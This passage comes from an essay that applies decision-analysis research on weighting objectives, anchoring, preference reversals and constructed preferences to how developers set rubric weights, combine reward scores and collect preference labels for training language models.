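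Marttunen and colleagues looked for such effects outside the laboratory, in a meta-analysis of 61 environmental and energy decisions. They compared the structure of each list of objectives with the weights participants gave. Hierarchical weighting seemed sensitive to this kind of asymmetry between branches. The evidence is weaker than an experiment's, because whoever drew up the lists may have structured them around what mattered. Still, the result agrees with the laboratory finding that an objective gets more weight when it sits higher in a hierarchy.

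Correcting one bias can therefore make another worse. Marttunen and colleagues prefer working from the bottom up, because clients who have already weighted the details understand the ranges better when they weight the main branches. Some analysts have instead hidden the details until clients had weighted the main branches. In one of Pöyhönen's experiments, participants who knew more about how the method worked showed less bias. Her participants were mostly students with no stake in the outcome, so this is encouraging but not strong evidence.

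### Do people simply give everything equal weight?

The equalizing bias is a tendency to give all objectives similar weights. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt list it among the biases that are hard to correct, but Marttunen and colleagues found no evidence of it in their 61 cases. They point out that most of the evidence for the bias comes from other tasks, in which people divide money among investments or probability among events.

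Average weights can misrepresent the individuals in a group. In large groups, the average weight on each of n objectives tends towards 1/n, but this doesn't mean that each person values the objectives equally. If one person's weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and another's are 0.2 and 0.8, the averages are 0.5 and 0.5. Pöyhönen made a similar objection to earlier studies of splitting, which had drawn conclusions about individuals from group averages. Her own experiment then found the effect of list structure in individuals too. A developer who averages the weights of many rubric writers could produce nearly equal weights that none of them would accept.

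The recommended remedy is to have people rank the objectives before assigning ratios, or to elicit weights hierarchically. Marttunen and colleagues collected experiments that compared hierarchical weighting with weighting the whole list at once. In every one, the hierarchical weights were more spread out. This supports the advice only indirectly, because weights that are more spread out are not necessarily more accurate.

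The response scale can also flatten weights, even without any psychological bias. On a scale from 1 to 9, the most important of ten attributes can get at most half the total weight (9/18), even if the client gives every other attribute a 1. Likewise, in a rubric with ten criteria worth 1 to 10 points each, a single essential criterion can carry at most 10/19 of the total.

### Starting points and measuring rods

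Anchoring occurs when people start from a given number and adjust too little. In midvalue splitting, the analyst's first suggestion may be that number. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025) tested this in *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* with 320 people choosing a hypothetical apartment by rent (€700 to €1,500) and distance to work.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups. One group saw two low suggestions for the midpoint of the rent range, €860 and €1,020, before giving their own number. Another saw two high ones, €1,340 and €1,180. The other three saw a low suggestion followed by a high one, a high one followed by a low one, or no suggestion.

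With 0 as the bottom of the rent range and 1 as the top, the low group put the midpoint at 0.42 on average and the high group at 0.49, a difference of about €56. For distance to work, the averages were 0.40 and 0.45. The shift also affected the overall values. Participants had earlier matched a third apartment to two others in a way that would give it a value of 0.5 if their answers were consistent. The low group's curves gave it 0.52 and the high group's 0.59.

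Leaving out the suggestion, or giving one from each end, produced rent midpoints between 0.43 and 0.46. Nobody knows the participants' true midpoints, though, and a figure between two biased ones is not necessarily right. When the question was about distance to work, the groups given suggestions from both ends had midpoints no higher than the low group's. Giving no suggestion is at least the simpler remedy. The questions are also hard. Of the 404 people who finished the questionnaire, the researchers excluded 84, about one in five, because their midpoints were outside the range or all identical.

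Trade-off questions have no obvious starting number, but the attribute used to measure the others can have a similar effect. A client who says how accurate the 800-word answer must be starts from 60 per cent and works upwards. If the client stops too soon, at 68 instead of 70, the swing in length seems less valuable than it is. Its weight falls from 0.20 to 0.17, and a point of accuracy appears to be worth 75 words instead of 60.

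In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) examined how weights change with the attribute used as the reference in trade-off questions. In a second task from the same questionnaire, with 336 usable responses, participants ranked rent, distance to work and distance to the shops, then answered trade-off questions that used either the most or the least important attribute as the reference. The most important attribute received an average weight of 0.592 when it was the reference and 0.553 when the least important attribute was. The middle attribute's average weight was 0.272 in the first case and 0.331 in the second. These average differences are modest, but one participant's weight on the middle attribute changed by 0.66.

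The proposed remedy, the best–worst trade-off method, finds the weights that best fit both sets of answers. It gave the most important attribute an average weight of 0.581. Sun and colleagues conclude that the method reduces the bias, but they calculated the combined weights from the same answers that had produced the other two sets of weights, so a result between the two was largely to be expected. A stronger test would be whether people prefer the choices that the combined weights imply.

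In the 1995 experiments on ranges, trade-off questions put more weight on the most important attribute than swing weighting did. Swing weighting may err in the opposite direction. Sun and colleagues cite an experiment on a task with known answers, in which swing weights were too low for the more important attributes and too high for the less important ones. Using both procedures might therefore roughly bracket the client's real weight, which is a better reason for cross-checking than hoping they will agree. Riabacke, Danielson and Ekenberg (2012), in *State-of-the-Art Prescriptive Criteria Weight Elicitation*, warn that stated weights can depend heavily on how people are asked for them.

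A biased weight does not always lead to a biased decision. *Cognitive Biases and Mitigation Strategies within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, 2026) reports experiments in which people's attachment to the existing option affected their weights, but the full procedure greatly reduced its effect on the final result.

### How developers set the weights in a rubric

A rubric criterion that an answer either meets or fails has a defined range, from failing to meeting it, so asking about its importance is less vague than asking about the importance of accuracy in general. But the question is still vague if the criterion is worded broadly. An answer can fail "The answer is accurate" by getting one date wrong or by recommending a dangerous dose, and a writer who has the dose in mind will assign far too many points for the date.

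A language model often assigns the weights. *Focal Reward* (2026) prompted GPT-4o to weight each criterion by its relevance and importance to the question, with the weights summing to 1. This is the simplest form of direct rating. Language models may not make the same errors as people, but recent studies have measured how well their weights perform.

In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) changed only the weights, keeping the criteria and the verdicts on each answer the same. They counted how often the weighted total was higher for the preferred answer in pairs from six benchmarks. Averaging their results across the benchmarks gives the following figures.

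| How the weights were set | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 73.0 |
| A language model assigns numbers directly | 73.2 |
| A language model assigns broad importance levels | 74.5 |
| Less weight for correlated criteria | 74.7 |
| A language model compares criteria two at a time | 75.7 |

Numerical weights that a model assigned directly were only slightly better than equal weights overall, and were worse on two of the six benchmarks. Broad levels did better. This fits Pöyhönen's suspicion that the numbers people give often reflect little more than a ranking, though the numbers here came from a model.

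The best method asked a model which of two criteria mattered more, in both orders, and ignored the answer if it changed with the order. It then applied the same ratio between the two weights to every accepted comparison. With a ratio of 3, two criteria would get weights of 0.75 and 0.25 whether the first mattered slightly more or vastly more. A swing question is designed to elicit the strength of preference, but here it was set by the ratio, which Yang and colleagues chose separately for each benchmark. Some of the method's advantage may therefore come from tuning, although accuracy changed little once the ratio was 2 or more.

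The differences grew when Yang and colleagues used the totals as rewards in training. On a benchmark that corrects for answer length, one small model won 16.7 per cent of comparisons before training, 19.1 per cent after training with equal weights and 23.5 per cent after training with the weights from paired comparisons. For a stronger model, the figures were 42.1, 43.7 and 46.4 per cent. Weights can therefore change what a policy learns to write even when they hardly change which of two existing answers wins. However, the benchmarks measure agreement with general preference labels, and no person stated or approved the trade-offs in the weights.

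Better criteria can matter more than better weights. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, tested rubrics on 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons. Criteria that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any sample answers gave 42.9 per cent accuracy, worse than using no rubric. After the researchers refined the criteria, accuracy was 70.0 per cent with equal weights, 72.4 per cent with weights from a language model and 73.3 per cent with weights that allowed for correlation between criteria. The last two results differ by about three pairs.

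### Near-duplicate criteria

Yang and colleagues give an example in which three overlapping criteria all reward the same recommendation. With equal weights, an answer that makes the recommendation scores higher than a more informative one that explains benefits and drawbacks. This resembles the splitting bias, but it can occur without anyone misjudging anything, because the points from the three criteria are added together.

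Shen and colleagues' method deliberately splits criteria. When more than two sample answers meet a criterion, a language model breaks it into finer ones, and the average rubric grows from about seven criteria to about twenty. The method then removes overlapping criteria and gives less weight to those whose verdicts tend to agree. But verdicts can agree even when the criteria cover different concerns. For example, good medical answers may usually give both the right diagnosis and the right dose, and a patient needs both. A developer can use correlation to decide which criteria to examine, and a person can then apply the analyst's test of whether one criterion would still matter if the other stayed the same.

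*Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) argues against merging similar criteria. Its method has a language model write criteria from several roles and deletes only exact duplicates. The paper argues that if several roles independently raise a similar point, it is probably important, and merging the criteria would weaken it. This might be reasonable with independent people, but the roles all come from language models that may share the same habits. Even among people, the number who mention a concern is a poor guide to how much meeting it, rather than failing it, is worth. A developer could merge the criteria, record how many roles raised the point, and ask for one weight.

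A prompt in *Eat Your Precision* (2026) comes closer to a trade-off question. It addresses rubrics that mostly reward including things, so an answer can gain points by adding material. Under the prompt, the grading model must give a criterion such as "no incorrect statements" a weight at least as large as what an answer could gain by meeting more of the other criteria. If padding could earn 12 points, avoiding errors should be worth at least 12.

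To a decision analyst, this weight mixes two purposes, stating a preference and deterring padding. The trade-off between a false statement and a useful detail should not depend on how many details the rubric lists, but a weight meant to deter padding has to depend on that number. Developers may well need such a weight in training, but they should not treat it as a measure of how much people mind errors.

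Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, also object to fixed points because they reflect how much a criterion should count, not how well it distinguishes between outputs in the current round of training. Their method treats the verdicts like exam answers and uses them to estimate a single underlying quality. This can give a better training signal if all the criteria measure the same thing. But if the criteria represent separate goals, a criterion doesn't deserve more weight just because it distinguishes better between the current outputs. A criterion that every output meets can safely keep its weight, since it adds the same points to each.

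### Adding up several reward scores

Developers also combine whole reward scores into a total using weights they choose, for example with one score for correctness, one for style and a penalty for length. In a common form of training, a policy writes a group of outputs for the same request and learns from how far each output's total is above or below the group's average.

*Decomposer* (2026), which describes a system for turning symbolic music into programs, warns that the score with the largest variation can dominate a weighted total of scores, whatever the intended weights. Sometimes it should. For example, a client who values a point of accuracy at 60 words wants length to decide between outputs that differ by 500 words and only two points. But it is a mistake when the scales are arbitrary, as when a developer adds a score from 0 to 100 to one from 0 to 1 and gives both a weight of 0.5.

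*MO-GRPO* (2025) and *GDPO* (2026) deal with this by rescaling each score before adding them. The usual rescaling subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. Each weight then applies to one standard deviation of its score, which changes in size during training. Suppose a group's outputs have a standard deviation of 10 points in accuracy and 150 words in length. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, a point of accuracy is worth 0.8/10 divided by 0.2/150, or 60 words. If the policy improves until the standard deviation in accuracy is 2.5 points, and the one in length stays the same, a point is worth 240 words.

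The client who repeated 0.8 and 0.2 after the range had shrunk made the same error, except that here the arithmetic produces it automatically. Rescaling may still help the policy learn from every score, but a developer who wants a constant exchange rate would have to adjust the weights as the spreads change or give each score a fixed, meaningful scale at the start.

Weights may also fail to control what a policy learns. *GDPO* reports that when one objective is much easier than the others, a policy often pursues it regardless of the weights. Increasing the weight on the harder objective worked less well than giving credit for the easier one only when the output also did well on the harder one. This condition changes the preferences the reward expresses, since brevity, for instance, might now earn nothing in an incorrect answer. An analyst would want the client to approve this kind of interaction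 between objectives.

### Weights inferred from choices

Annotators who choose between whole answers don't state weights, so they can't make several of these errors. They can't repeat an importance rating after a range has changed, spread points too evenly, or anchor on a suggested midpoint. Choosing between answers does introduce other distortions.

Suppose a developer fits a model that adds 0.06 to the score for each point of accuracy and subtracts 0.001 for each word. One point of accuracy is then worth 60 words, whatever range the answers covered. If annotators' preferences stay the same and the model has the right form, a narrower range of accuracy in the data makes the estimate less certain but doesn't bias it. Entering the same criterion twice doesn't double its influence either, because a simple fit without a penalty on large weights divides the original weight between the two copies.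 The splitting bias could return if annotators add up points on a checklist before they choose, because their choices would then reflect the checklist's weights.

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) fitted rubric weights in this way in *From Constitutions to Control*, but they used rankings made by language models. They turned Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria and used only 89, because many of the others described behaviour that rarely or never appeared in their experiments. Stated weights have an advantage for such criteria, because a person answering a swing question can give a heavy weight to a harm that none of the sampled answers contained.

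## Preferences that depend on how the question is asked

Suppose a client tells an analyst that one percentage point of accuracy is worth 60 words, and then has to choose between a 300-word answer that is 90 per cent accurate and a 600-word answer that is 95 per cent accurate. At that rate the five extra points are worth the 300 extra words, so the client should find the two answers equally good. But when psychologists had people adjust two options until they were equally good, and later asked them to choose between the two, people tended to pick the one that was better on the more important attribute. The client may therefore use one exchange rate when stating trade-offs and another when choosing, and a reward model fitted to preference labels learns the one used in choosing.

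*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews two decades of such findings. They conflict with procedure invariance, the assumption in rational choice theory that a person's order of preference should not depend on how they are asked.

### Why the same person gives different answers

A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering a question, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. Slovic illustrates the idea with a joke about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks the third umpire fits the research best, at least for complex and perhaps unfamiliar options such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. By contrast, an annotator choosing between a correct sum and a wrong one hardly needs to construct a preference.

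An annotator might prefer the long answer on Monday and the short one on Thursday because they construct their preference when asked, or they may have made a slip. Slips follow no pattern, so they mostly cancel out over many labels. But a constructed preference shifts with the wording, the order or the type of response requested, so collecting more labels in the same way repeats the shift.

The annotator may also have no opinion and answer only because the task requires it. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) calls such answers non-attitudes. The term comes from research on public opinion, where Philip Converse found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated.

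A separate problem is that annotators can read the same question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both can be consistent in their answers, so asking the same question again won't reveal the difference. A developer has to ask them what they took the word to mean.

An annotator who picks answer A in 75 per cent of contexts may have a real but weak preference for it, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such labels can be defensible. Training on them is harder to defend if the other 25 per cent are exactly the contexts in which A appeared second.

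### Choosing, pricing and matching

Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran one of their best-known experiments on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. Participants chose between two bets and later gave the lowest price at which they would sell each. The safer bet had an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The long shot had a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average. Participants chose the two about equally often, but they priced the long shot higher about 88 per cent of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87 per cent priced the long shot higher.

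The usual explanation is that when people are asked to name a price, they anchor on the amount they could win. In a later experiment, researchers replaced some of the cash prizes with things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners, which translate less directly into a price. Preference reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent.

Many economists expected the effect to disappear under better conditions. David Grether and Charles Plott designed experiments to address thirteen possible objections, including weak incentives and the possibility that people behave oddly when psychologists run the experiment, and still found reversals. Other researchers eventually eliminated reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, but annotators seldom work under similar conditions.

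A second effect is that people give more weight to the attribute they regard as most important when they choose between options than when they adjust the options to be equally attractive. In 1988 Slovic and two colleagues asked people to choose between two road safety programmes. Programme X cost $55 million and saved more lives than programme Y, but at a higher cost per life. 67 per cent chose X. Other groups saw the same figures with one missing and filled it in to make the programmes equally attractive. If someone thought X would match Y at $40 million, then X at $55 million was too expensive, and the researchers inferred a preference for Y. Only 4 per cent of the inferred preferences favoured X.

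This is called the prominence effect. Slovic and his colleagues suggest that people who have to choose look for a reason, and "it saves more lives" is easy to defend. People who have to fill in a number must work out a trade-off instead.

Preference labels are choices, so they may exaggerate the importance of whichever attribute annotators find easiest to defend. If that attribute is accuracy, the labels might imply that a point of accuracy is worth 100 words when the same annotators would have said 60. This extrapolates from experiments in which participants compared options described by two numbers, whereas annotators compare two pieces of prose.

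Switching from choices to ratings would not produce a neutral measure either. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) distinguishes judging options side by side from judging each on its own. People find it hard to tell whether a 300-word answer is too long until they see a 150-word answer next to it, so length may count for more in a comparison than in a rating. A high rating may also express general approval rather than a considered trade-off. *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) makes a similar argument about the dollar amounts people give in surveys and on juries.

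### Sure outcomes and gambles

When the doctor who was comparing cities matched Boston with a 75 per cent chance of San Francisco, she was answering a probability-equivalent question. A certainty-equivalent question fixes the gamble and asks which sure outcome would match it. Both methods rely on the same equation, in which S is the sure outcome, G and L are the better and worse outcomes of the gamble, and p is the probability of G:

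U(S) = pU(G) + (1 − p)U(L)

In theory, it makes no difference whether the client supplies the certain amount or the probability. *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement* describes a direct test, in which people answer one kind of question and later a linked question of the other kind. Someone who says that £40 for certain matches a 50 per cent chance of £100 should answer "50 per cent" when asked what chance of £100 matches £40.

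Hershey, Kunreuther and Schoemaker (1981), in *Sources of Indeterminacy in von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions*, reviewed 28 utility curves from five earlier studies, with each curve split at a target level of wealth or return. In the studies that used certainty equivalents, 16 of 17 curves were risk-seeking below the target and 13 of 17 were risk-averse above it. In the studies that used probability equivalents, the pattern reversed, with 9 of 11 curves risk-averse below the target and 8 of 11 risk-seeking above it.

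The five studies may also have differed in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the question. Hershey and colleagues then ran their own experiments, and their 1982 article, *Sources of Bias in Assessment Procedures for Utility Functions*, reports that certainty-equivalent questions generally produced more risk-seeking answers. That agrees with the older curves below the target but not above it. According to a later study, *Bias in Utility Assessments*, both the size and the direction of the bias depend on the gamble.

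Analysts can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the question. *Lottery Equivalents* proposes comparing a gamble with another gamble instead of a sure outcome, so that neither option has the special appeal of certainty. If a developer asked annotators about a policy that alternates between excellent and poor answers, their responses would probably depend on whether they were comparing it with a policy of consistent quality or with another variable one.

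### Repeated questions in AI feedback

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two collections of human ratings. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot replies, and PluriHarms contains people's ratings of how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart.

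In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20 per cent) were inconsistent. The median annotator's rate was much higher, at 56 per cent, so people with rates that high must have supplied only a minority of the pairs. In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 pairs (36 per cent) were inconsistent. However, those pairs came from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of the seven, one prompt was more harmful than the other, so some of the gaps were justified.

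The three remaining PluriHarms pairs are a better test because the prompts in each pair request the same thing in different words. In 71 per cent of cases, the two scores differed by 15 points or less, and in 17 per cent by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise its power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a constructed preference, but the annotator may instead have read the second prompt as ordinary engineering.

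Researchers examined 44 cases from PRISM in which a person gave the same prompt and reply scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as errors in doing the task and 1 as a real but unsettled opinion. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

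These proportions depend heavily on the researchers' judgement. They separated non-attitudes from constructed preferences mainly by judging whether the content gave anyone a basis for an opinion, so the finding that greetings produced only non-attitudes is not independent of that judgement. The 44 cases also cannot be used to estimate how often repeated ratings agree, because the researchers chose only cases where the ratings disagreed.

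Inconsistency also affects aggregate ratings. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The paper's analysis reports the 13 points as a gap between two groups, although its abstract presents them as the shift in mean ratings caused by filtering. If both halves rated the same prompts equally often, dropping the less consistent half would raise the average by only about 6.6 points.

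The filtered verdicts aren't necessarily better. Removing annotators at random would also flip some close majorities. Also, an annotator who rates everything 100 is perfectly consistent, so some of the link between consistency and high harm ratings could arise because people at the top of the scale have no room to vary. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

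The tests are still useful, and a small version takes little work. A developer could repeat a few dozen items, reword some and reverse the order of others. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend dropping non-attitudes, rewriting questions that mislead people and interpreting constructed preferences with caution. They found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so screening people in advance is unlikely to replace the tests.

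### Preparing the people who answer

One response is to help people answer the way the model assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a game in which a delivery vehicle moves around a grid, gaining and losing points. Participants first learned the scoring rules, then compared pairs of short stretches of driving.

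Two people who know the same scoring rules can still disagree about which of two stretches of behavior is better. One may add up the points collected in each stretch, while the other may judge how far each decision fell short of the best one available, a quantity called regret. A stretch in which a vehicle picks up coins while driving away from its destination can earn more points than the alternative and still have higher regret. Anyone fitting a reward function has to assume one of these methods, and will misread the labels if participants used the other.

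The researchers tested three interventions, each aimed at either points or regret. The first displayed the relevant number next to each stretch. The second trained participants to calculate it, with practice and feedback. The third changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for points or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. The researchers also fitted reward functions to the labels and checked how often those functions led to near-perfect play.

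| Intervention | Target | Choices closer to target than control group's? | Fitted reward function better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the number | Points | Yes | Yes |
| Display the number | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Train people to calculate it | Points | Yes | No, worse |
| Train people to calculate it | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Train in one game, label in another | Points | Yes | Yes |
| Train in one game, label in another | Regret | No | Yes |
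| Change the question | Points | Slightly | Yes |
| Change the question | Regret | Slightly, but not significantly | Yes |

The display groups had about 40 people each, while the other groups had only nine or ten. Displaying the number is also impractical outside an experiment, because a developer who could calculate it would already have the reward function. Regret training failed to carry over to a new game. The researchers suspected fatigue, and participants in that group reported more trouble concentrating.

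Rewording the question is much easier, but the effects are hard to predict. In a version of the game with random teleportation, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to draw attention to where the vehicle was likely to end up. Instead, the wording significantly shifted choices towards regret.

In all these experiments, the researchers told participants what counted as success. The interventions therefore helped people make choices that served a goal they already knew. They didn't test whether preparation helps people who are still working out what they value, as people usually are when preferences are constructed. The difference between points and regret also largely disappears when annotators judge single chatbot answers, though it should matter for AI agents that carry out long tasks.

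*Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* describes a procedure in which people learn the methods and practise on a familiar decision before turning to the problem of interest. Two managers of oyster habitats used it on a real problem, and their weights appeared free of the prominence effect. With only two people, this shows little more than that the procedure is workable.

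### Correcting the answers afterwards

The other response keeps the question and adjusts the answers. *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) reports such an adjustment for the two kinds of gamble question. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory describes how people actually choose under risk. According to the theory, people give losses more weight than equal gains and misjudge how much probabilities should count. The researchers used the theory to work backwards from people's answers to their utilities, and in an experiment the gap between the two methods disappeared.

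The doctor's answer can illustrate part of the idea. Suppose she thinks of Boston as already hers, so that San Francisco would be a gain and Ann Arbor a loss, and suppose losses count double for her. If u is Boston's utility, a 75 per cent chance of gaining 1 − u has to balance a 25 per cent chance of losing u:

0.75(1 − u) = 2 × 0.25 × u

This gives u = 0.6, compared with 0.75 without the correction. The corrected figure matches the 60 she gave Boston when no gamble was involved, so her caution may have been a reaction to the form of the question. But if she does dislike risking her career on a gamble, the same arithmetic has removed something she cares about. Bleichrodt and colleagues recommend corrected utilities when it is impossible to address the biases in interactive sessions, which suggests they see the formula as second best to talking to her.

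Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, apply a correction to preference labels. They start from a version of the Bradley–Terry model with an extra parameter, β, for how reliably choices follow scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

With β at 1, this is the usual formula. With β at 0.1, a gap of 3 means A wins 57 times in 100 instead of 95, so a label for B is hardly surprising and has little influence on the fit. Developers normally use one value of β for every label. Horter and colleagues instead use a language model to estimate the probability that each choice reflects a cognitive bias, and they give choices with a higher probability a lower β.

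The estimate depends on which answer the annotator chose. In a well-known puzzle, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student concerned with social justice, and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second, although it can't be more probable than the first. The method gives little weight to a label from someone who picks the second answer and full weight to a label from someone who picks the first.

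Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions designed to trigger such biases. They simulated the labels so that three quarters favoured the biased answer and one quarter favoured the correct answer. On the larger dataset, the model answered correctly 42.4 per cent of the time before training on these labels, less than 2 per cent after ordinary training, and 67.6 per cent after training with the adjusted β.

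The benefit depended on how accurately the language model acting as judge detected each kind of bias. For the 21 kinds it detected with more than 85 per cent accuracy, correct answers rose by over 80 points compared with ordinary training. For the four kinds where its accuracy was below 55 per cent, they rose by at most one point. The researchers also used some examples with known answers to calibrate the judge and to decide how strongly β should respond.

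Each question in these datasets had an answer that counted as correct, so a biased choice was also wrong. But when an annotator has to choose between accuracy and brevity, neither choice counts as correct. If the judge calls a preference for the shorter answer biased, β falls and the judge's view of the trade-off replaces the annotator's. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism but say they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological research has shown that people choose less rationally. That restriction would rule out reinterpreting many of the preferences developers collect.

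### What a correction could be correct about

Horter and colleagues assume that people have true preferences which bias obscures. Someone who sides with the third umpire could argue that there is nothing underneath:

1. A correction is right only if it brings an answer closer to what the person already preferred.
2. Equivalent questions lead the same person to different preferences.
3. None of those questions has a better claim than the others to reveal what the person really prefers.
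4. The person therefore had no preference before the question, and no correction can come closer to it.

The experiments support the second premise for gambles, public programmes and some harm ratings. But most reworded PluriHarms prompts got similar scores, so the argument applies to only some labels.

The third premise is true of the casino bets, as far as anyone knows. Researchers describe the long shot as "overpriced" relative to people's choices, but Slovic points out that calling it that doesn't make the choice the true preference. In other cases one answer is clearly worse. If an annotator prefers whichever reply appears first, hardly anyone, including the annotator, would defend letting the order decide. People often want to sort out such conflicts themselves. *Eliciting public values for complex policy decisions* describes West German forums on energy policy where participants were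 eager to resolve inconsistencies between their intuitions and the formal model.

Even if the second and third premises hold, it doesn't follow that the person has no preference. Two thermometers that disagree don't show that there is no temperature, even if we can't tell which is better. A person who gives conflicting answers may have a stable preference that the questions distort, or no preference at all. Or they may fall in between, with firm general values, such as not wanting to mislead readers, but without having worked out what those values imply for 300 extra words.

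Some decision researchers accept that people construct their preferences but reject the first premise. In *Valuing Environmental Resources*, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic criticised surveys that ask people to put a price on wetlands or clean air, and recommended building up the value attribute by attribute. Survey designers would then work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". An architect can correct a fault in a building without an earlier building to compare it with. Similarly, a client's weights can be faulty because they ignore the ranges of the attributes or count one benefit twice, even if the client had no weights before the interview. Slovic wants the process to be transparent, logical and free of arbitrariness.

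Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, call for a "building code" for measuring preferences and add that the code must suit its purpose, which may be prediction or design. A developer who wants to predict which answer users will pick should leave the prominence effect in, because users will show it too. A developer deciding how an assistant should trade accuracy against brevity has reason to remove it, unless people would defend it on reflection.

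I think the constructive reply succeeds against the argument, but it provides less than a single correct set of weights.

Two careful procedures might lead the same client to different rates, such as 60 and 90 words per point, without either procedure being flawed. A developer could then treat the rate as a range and ask for a firmer answer only if the difference would change what the policy writes.

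### When training supplies the answer

Slovic describes the philosopher Douglas MacLean's worry about doctors who help patients decide on treatment. If patients form their preferences during the conversation, the doctor helps shape them and must do so consciously and without dominating the patient. Preparing annotators raises the same concern, as well as a statistical one.

Suppose a developer plans to fit an additive model and trains annotators to score answers by adding up points for accuracy, brevity and a confident tone. The model will fit their labels well because the annotators have learned the same rule, even if that rule doesn't describe what they care about. An annotator who dislikes confidence in wrong answers, for example, can't express that by adding points, and the developer couldn't tell from the good fit that this preference was missing.

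The delivery game provides some evidence that training people to follow a labeling rule more closely doesn't always improve the fitted reward function. Participants trained to count points followed that rule more closely, yet the reward functions fitted to their labels performed worse than those from untrained participants. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think this happened because the reward function is hard to recover from points alone. They could detect the problem because they had written the true scoring rules, whereas a developer collecting opinions about chatbot answers has no such rules to check against.

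Analysts also train their clients, but much of that training explains the question, such as what the range is, what a swing means, and which attributes overlap. A client can understand all this and still have preferences that fail the test for preferential independence, and the analyst then changes the formula. Developers could give annotators the same freedom by teaching them to notice length or check a claim without telling them how to combine the results. Developers could also leave some annotators untrained and have both groups compare the same pairs. Where the groups disagree, the training has changed the answers, and the annotators' judgment is a better guide than the fitted model to whether the change is an improvement.

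## Contradictory answers and how they are resolved

An additive formula with three attributes has three weights that must sum to 1, so two trade-off questions are enough to find them, but a careful analyst asks a third. Suppose the client who cares about accuracy and length also wants answers to list their sources. She says the full swing in accuracy, from 60 to 100 per cent, is worth four times the full swing in length, from 800 words to 200, and the swing in length is worth twice as much as having sources. These answers imply that the swing in accuracy is worth eight times as much as having sources. But when the analyst asks her to compare those two directly, she says the swing in accuracy is worth five times as much.

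If the analyst had stopped after two questions, the weights would have been 0.73, 0.18 and 0.09, with no sign of an error. Two answers always fit two unknowns perfectly, so only additional answers can reveal a mistake. Preference datasets contain far more labels than an analyst could collect, but few of those labels can be checked against one another. If a developer never shows an annotator the same pair twice, or all three pairings of three responses, the developer will rarely see that annotator contradict themselves.

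Some contradictions arise because the analyst's questions are unfamiliar to the client. Clemen and Anderson, in *Method vs. Preference Learning In Decision Analytic Preference Assessment*, point out that decision analysis assumes "coherent and unique" preferences, whereas people often answer inconsistently when a decision is new to them. The three-step procedure in *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* starts by teaching the method. The analyst gives people a set of values and asks for judgements that follow from them, on tasks unrelated to the decision. For example, the analyst might say that a point of accuracy is worth 60 words and ask which of two answers to prefer. Because trainees aren't using their own values, a wrong answer suggests that they are having trouble with the method. Contradictions that remain after this training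 and practice on a familiar decision are more likely to concern what people want.

### Four responses to a contradiction

The analyst could average the client's three answers by spreading the discrepancy evenly over them, which gives ratios of about 3.4, 1.7 and 5.8, and weights of 0.68, 0.20 and 0.12. This works well if her answers contain only random slips, but if she misread one question, averaging carries part of the misreading into every weight. She also never stated any of those three ratios and might reject them all.

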